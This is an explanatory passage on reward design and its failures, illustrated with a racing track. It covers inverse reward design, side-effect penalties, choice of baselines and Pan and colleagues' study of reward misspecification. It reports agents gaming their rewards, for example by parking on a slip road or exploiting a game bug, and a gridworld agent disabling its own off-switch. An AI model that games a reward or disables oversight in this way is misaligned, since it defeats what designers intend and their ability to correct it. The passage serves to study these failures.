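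The usual remedy is to put the missing information in the state. If the state records which side the car took at the first post, the designer can give a point for taking the same side at the second. Similarly, for a racing rule that lets a driver move only once to defend a position, the state must record whether the car has already moved, so that the reward can depend on it and the agent can act on it. Each added piece of memory gives the agent more states to learn about, and Abel and colleagues doubt that rewards based on the full history are practical to learn from.

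Another remedy is to use several scores instead of one. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proves that a reward with several dimensions can characterise every set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases. On the track with two posts, the designer could keep a separate score that adds 1 for passing the first post on the left and subtracts 1 for passing the second on the left. Both acceptable laps total 0, and the unacceptable ones total +1 and −1. Requiring a total between −0.5 and 0.5 therefore allows only the acceptable laps.

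This works for deterministic policies. If the constraint applies to an average and the agent can act at random, it can switch between the two unacceptable laps and still average 0. Similarly, the agent with an allowance for time on the grass could cut across it on one lap in fifteen.

Abel and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. It compares each acceptable policy with those that differ from it by a single action, and uses linear programming to find rewards that make the acceptable ones score higher. As with the method of Sowerby and colleagues, the designer must already know the acceptable policies and how the environment responds to every action.

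They also show that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments without having one reward that works in both. A single reward function may therefore not work for every racing circuit. Gran Turismo Sophy's designers used different penalties at Sarthe, though for practical reasons and not because of this theorem.

The main task on the imaginary track, driving the fastest lap within the limits, doesn't have this problem because the state shows at every step whether the car is on the grass. The harder question for a designer in this position is what the agent will do when it encounters something the reward doesn't cover.

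### Reading the written reward as evidence

An agent normally treats its reward function as a complete statement of what the designer wants. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the agent treat it as evidence instead. Designers choose a reward by considering how the agent will behave in the environment they have in mind, so the reward is good evidence of what they want there but weak evidence of what they want elsewhere.

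Their method assumes that every reward is a weighted sum of measured features, such as seconds driven and seconds on the grass. Given the written weights w̃, it estimates how likely a candidate set of weights w is to be the true one:

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is the candidate's probability before the agent sees the written reward. The term φ̃ is the average features of the behavior that the written reward produces in the training environment, so w·φ̃ is the score that behavior would get if w were the true reward. A larger β means a more competent designer. Z(w) adds up the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written, which keeps a candidate from looking likely merely because it gives high scores to everything.

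Suppose the designer of the imaginary track chose between two rewards, one with a penalty of 3 per second on the grass and one without. The first produces the legal lap and the second produces the cut. Let β be 1, and let the agent initially assign equal probability to two possible intentions.

| What the designer wants | True return of the legal lap | True return of the cut | Chance of writing the penalty |
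|---|---|---|---|
| Grass costs 3 per second | −50 | −50.5 | 62% |
| Grass is free | −50 | −46 | 2% |

If the written reward includes the penalty, the agent can assign a 97 per cent probability to the designer wanting it to stay off the grass. But the training track had no gravel, so a designer who dislikes gravel and one who doesn't mind it would have written the same reward. If the next circuit has a gravel bed, the agent still assigns equal probability to both.

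The agent then has to act while uncertain about the reward. Suppose a line across the gravel takes 48 seconds, including 1 second on the gravel, and the penalty for gravel is either 0 or 3 points per second. The line returns −48 or −51, which averages −49.5 and is better than the legal lap's −50. An agent that maximises its average return will cross the gravel. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had their agent plan for the worst case among the likely rewards. Under that rule, the gravel line counts as −51 and the agent stays on the tarmac.

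### The lava experiment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that was supposed to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. The training map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass. The test maps also had lava on 5 per cent of their cells, and the designer had forgotten that lava might exist. The researchers measured failure as the share of runs in which the robot entered a lava cell.

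In the simplest version, the robot had a sensor for each kind of terrain, including lava. When it followed the written reward literally, it drove through the lava if that was the shortest way. With inverse reward design, it took into account that any weight on lava would have produced the same behavior in training, so it went around the lava.

Another version tested reward hacking. Two sets of sensors classified every cell the same way during training, but in the test one set registered lava as grass and the other as a target. The literal robot went to these false targets. The other robot headed for a cell that both sets registered as a target.

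In the harder versions, the robot had no lava sensor and instead received 50 numbers describing each cell. The designer's reward was a formula fitted to 1,000 examples of familiar terrain. The method still steered the robot away from lava. It did less well when a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target, because the label hid how unusual the lava looked. The literal robot also did worse in that case, since the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava cell as a target.

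Taking the worst case separately at each step worked better than taking it once for the whole path. The robot also needed a reference point, because adding a constant to a feature can change which option looks worst. The average features from training worked best. With that reference point, a robot in doubt tried to do what it would have done in training. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the best reference point to vary between tasks.

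A robot that plans for the worst case also avoids good surprises. It would avoid a pot of gold as carefully as it avoids lava, and a racing agent would refuse to drive on a new but legal section of track. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think the uncertainty will be more useful if the agent asks the designer about it. The method also takes a lot of computation, since each estimate requires working out how an agent would behave under many possible rewards, and it can't recover a true reward that isn't close to a weighted sum of the chosen features.

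Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) point out in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* that inverse reward design assumes the written reward is right for the training environment. For a racing designer, this is the most serious limitation. The time-only reward on the imaginary track violates the assumption because it produces the cut in training. Under the same assumptions as before, an agent whose reward contains no penalty concludes with 72 per cent confidence that the designer doesn't mind the grass. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, still assumes that the written reward produces nearly optimal behavior in training. The method can therefore protect an agent on new circuits, but not against a shortcut on the circuit where it learned.

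### Penalising lasting changes

A side-effect penalty takes a different approach and doesn't try to work out what the designer wants. It discourages the agent from changing its surroundings more than the task requires, on the assumption that most large changes are unwelcome. The agent receives its ordinary reward minus

b × d(s; s_base)

where b is a weight and d measures how far the current state s has moved from a baseline state s_base, such as the state at the start.

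The simplest measure asks whether the agent could get back to the baseline. It fails because every irreversible change gets the maximum penalty. An agent that has broken one vase has no further reason to spare the next hundred. Krakovna and colleagues instead count how many other states the agent has put out of reach:

d = (1/N) × Σ max(R(s_base; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The sum covers all N states x. R(s; x) is between 0 and 1 and measures how easily the agent can get from s to x. In the simplest case, it is the probability of ever getting there. The measure as a whole is called relative reachability.

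On the imaginary track, ten marker cones line the bend, and the car can flatten them but not stand them up again. At the start, the car can reach all 1,024 combinations of standing and flattened cones. After it hits one cone, it can reach only half of them, so d is 0.5. With b = 4, the penalty for hitting the cone is 2 points, so the agent will avoid it unless doing so takes more than 2 seconds, even though the designer never mentioned cones.

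A weakness of this measure is that each cone the agent hits adds less to d than the one before. The second cone halves the remaining combinations and so adds 0.25, and the tenth adds about 0.001. An agent that has already hit several cones therefore has little reason to avoid the rest, which is a milder form of the problem with the vases. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving states different weights, perhaps learned from human feedback, because people value some states much more than others.

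Relative reachability penalises lasting changes, so it also doesn't penalise a car for cutting across the infield, unless the tyres damage the turf. The cut breaks a rule, but once the car rejoins the track it can still reach every state it could reach before.

### Preserving the ability to do other things

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure change by how well the agent could still pursue other goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions that have nothing to do with its task. For each one, it learns Qᵢ(s, a), the return it could expect if it took action a now and then pursued that auxiliary reward as well as possible. Its actual reward is

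R(s, a) − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

where ∅ means doing nothing and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The denominator keeps the penalty from depending on the scale of the auxiliary rewards.

Suppose the racing agent has two auxiliary goals, one worth 10 points that involves a standing cone and one worth 6 points that involves reaching the pit lane. Flattening the cone reduces the first to 2 points and does not change the second. The total change is 8 out of 16 points, so with λ = 0.67 the agent loses 0.67 × 8/16, or about a third of a point.

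Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small gridworlds. The agent had to avoid wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its own off-switch, putting a vase back in danger after rescuing it, and blocking a pallet unrelated to its task. A version that planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model passed all five. Relative reachability, as first published, failed on the off-switch and the vase. As few as five random auxiliary rewards were enough, which suggests that an action that harms one goal often harms many others.

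The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that disables its off-switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. But Krakovna and colleagues say that penalising gains can also impede changes that people would welcome.

If λ is too large, the agent stops completing its task. In the gridworlds, reaching the goal earned 1 point and ended the episode, so the agent could no longer reach any auxiliary goal. The penalty for finishing was therefore exactly λ, and no agent with λ above 1 ever finished. On the imaginary track, a car that reaches the finish line after 50 seconds avoids losing another 50 points by crossing it, so λ would have to be above 50 to keep the car from finishing.

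### What to compare the agent with

Both methods need a baseline, and a badly chosen one creates new problems. Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated two of the problems in the table with gridworld tests and described the third with a driving example.

| Baseline | Known failure | How it might look in a race |
|---|---|---|
| The state at the start | The agent prevents changes it did not cause, such as a customer eating a dish of sushi | Blocking a rival that is about to hit a cone |
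| What would have happened if the agent had never acted | The agent undoes its own good work, such as rescuing a vase and then letting it break | Towing a stalled car off the track, collecting the reward and pushing it back |
| What would happen if the agent did nothing on this one step | The agent pays nothing for harm that doing nothing would also cause | Hitting a cone in a bend where a coasting car would hit it anyway |

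The last baseline did best in both groups' tests, but it works poorly for driving. If a driver on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes. Krakovna and colleagues note that an agent whose actions are compared with that crash would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car. Following the road would be a better baseline, but such a default is hard to define without tailoring it to the task.

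Comparing one step at a time also misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still intact at the next step, and by the time it breaks, the broken vase is part of the baseline. Both groups deal with this by simulating what would happen if the agent did nothing after each choice. A version by Turner and colleagues that learned without a model couldn't run this simulation, and it disabled the off-switch.

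These failures support the objection that side-effect penalties in general carry the same dangers as shaping rewards. They add terms that don't measure the true objective, and an agent may find an unintended way to score well on those terms, as the agent that put the vase back did. Potential-based shaping avoids such problems by leaving the best policies unchanged. A side-effect penalty can't do the same, because its purpose is to change which policy is best when the written reward is wrong.

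The designer therefore has to check the combined reward like any other. Suppose the measure detects tyre wear and subtracts 1.2 points for every second of driving. A skilled legal lap then returns −110 and a parked car returns −100, so the penalty meant to make the agent careful has made parking the best policy.

Neither method scales easily. Exact relative reachability compares every pair of states, which is impossible outside small grids. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) lists three limitations of attainable utility preservation: it needs the best achievable return for every auxiliary reward, it offers no principled way to choose λ, and it doesn't guarantee any particular rate of violations. The paper's method replaces the auxiliary returns with scores from any set of overseers, such as smaller AI models, and raises or lowers λ after each action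 depending on whether a violation occurred. In tests on programming tasks and text-based games, violation rates closely matched the chosen targets. But someone has to recognise a violation before λ can rise, so a shortcut that nobody notices won't raise it.

### Stronger agents and faulty rewards

A reward can contain a loophole for a long time before any agent is good enough to use it. The fixed penalty of 3 per second on the grass, for example, deters the cut only until an agent learns to cross the infield fast enough to gain more reward than it loses.

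Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) published an early systematic study of this effect, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting rules during an epidemic, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the Atari game Riverraid. Some gave an aim the wrong weight, some measured the wrong thing, and one measured the right thing in too small an area. They trained neural networks of very different sizes and scored each with both the faulty reward and the true one.

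In one traffic task, an agent controls a car joining a busy motorway. The true reward depends on average journey time, but the faulty reward depends on average speed. Agents with smaller networks merged, which slowed the other cars slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped the car on the slip road and left it there.

A simple calculation shows why this raises the average speed. Suppose ten cars are travelling at 20 m/s, and all eleven would travel at 18 m/s if the new car merged. If the new car stays put, its passenger never arrives, but the average speed is 18.2 m/s, because ten cars travel at 20 m/s and one at 0.

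With five of the nine rewards, larger networks did worse by the true measure. In four of these cases, the behavior changed abruptly at a certain network size, so it was hard to predict from the results of smaller networks. The fifth case is debatable, because the larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used so much insulin that treatment cost more. That is a failure only for a patient who cares mainly about cost.

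Larger networks did not cause this harm with the other four rewards. In one version of Riverraid, agents were rewarded for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, and the game's score was the measure of true performance. Agents with larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more. Some agents still exploited a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without doing anything.

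Training time and precision of control mattered as well as size. In another version of Riverraid, where the reward penalised jerky movement too lightly, longer training first raised and then lowered the true return. In a traffic task, letting the agent control its cars more precisely lowered the true return, while the return under the faulty reward stayed about the same. A designer who tests a reward with a small network, a short run or coarse controls may therefore approve one that fails in the final system.

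More capable agents don't always take more shortcuts. If the reward already makes the legal lap the best policy, a more skilled agent is less likely to take the shortcut. Pan and colleagues, by contrast, deliberately wrote faulty rewards. Some loopholes also don't require a larger model to find them, since even the smallest language models trained on the gridworld boat race settled on the loop.

Pan and colleagues also checked whether their faulty rewards were poor measures of the true ones. For most of them, the faulty and true returns were positively correlated across 30 runs of the same agent, even where hacking occurred. The correlation was weaker for fully trained agents than for agents early in training. A designer who compares a reward with human rankings should therefore include recordings from the strongest agents available, because a reward that ranks clumsy laps correctly may still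 misrank expert ones.

Finally, they tried to detect hacking without using the true reward. They took a small network whose behavior people had judged acceptable and measured how much another agent's choices differed from the network's in the same situations. On the best task, when given one problematic and one acceptable agent at random, the detectors picked out the problematic one 89 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. But each of the three detectors they reported scored below 60 per cent on at least one of the five tasks. A large difference also isn't always a bad sign, since a car that has found a faster legal way to drive will differ from the trusted one too.
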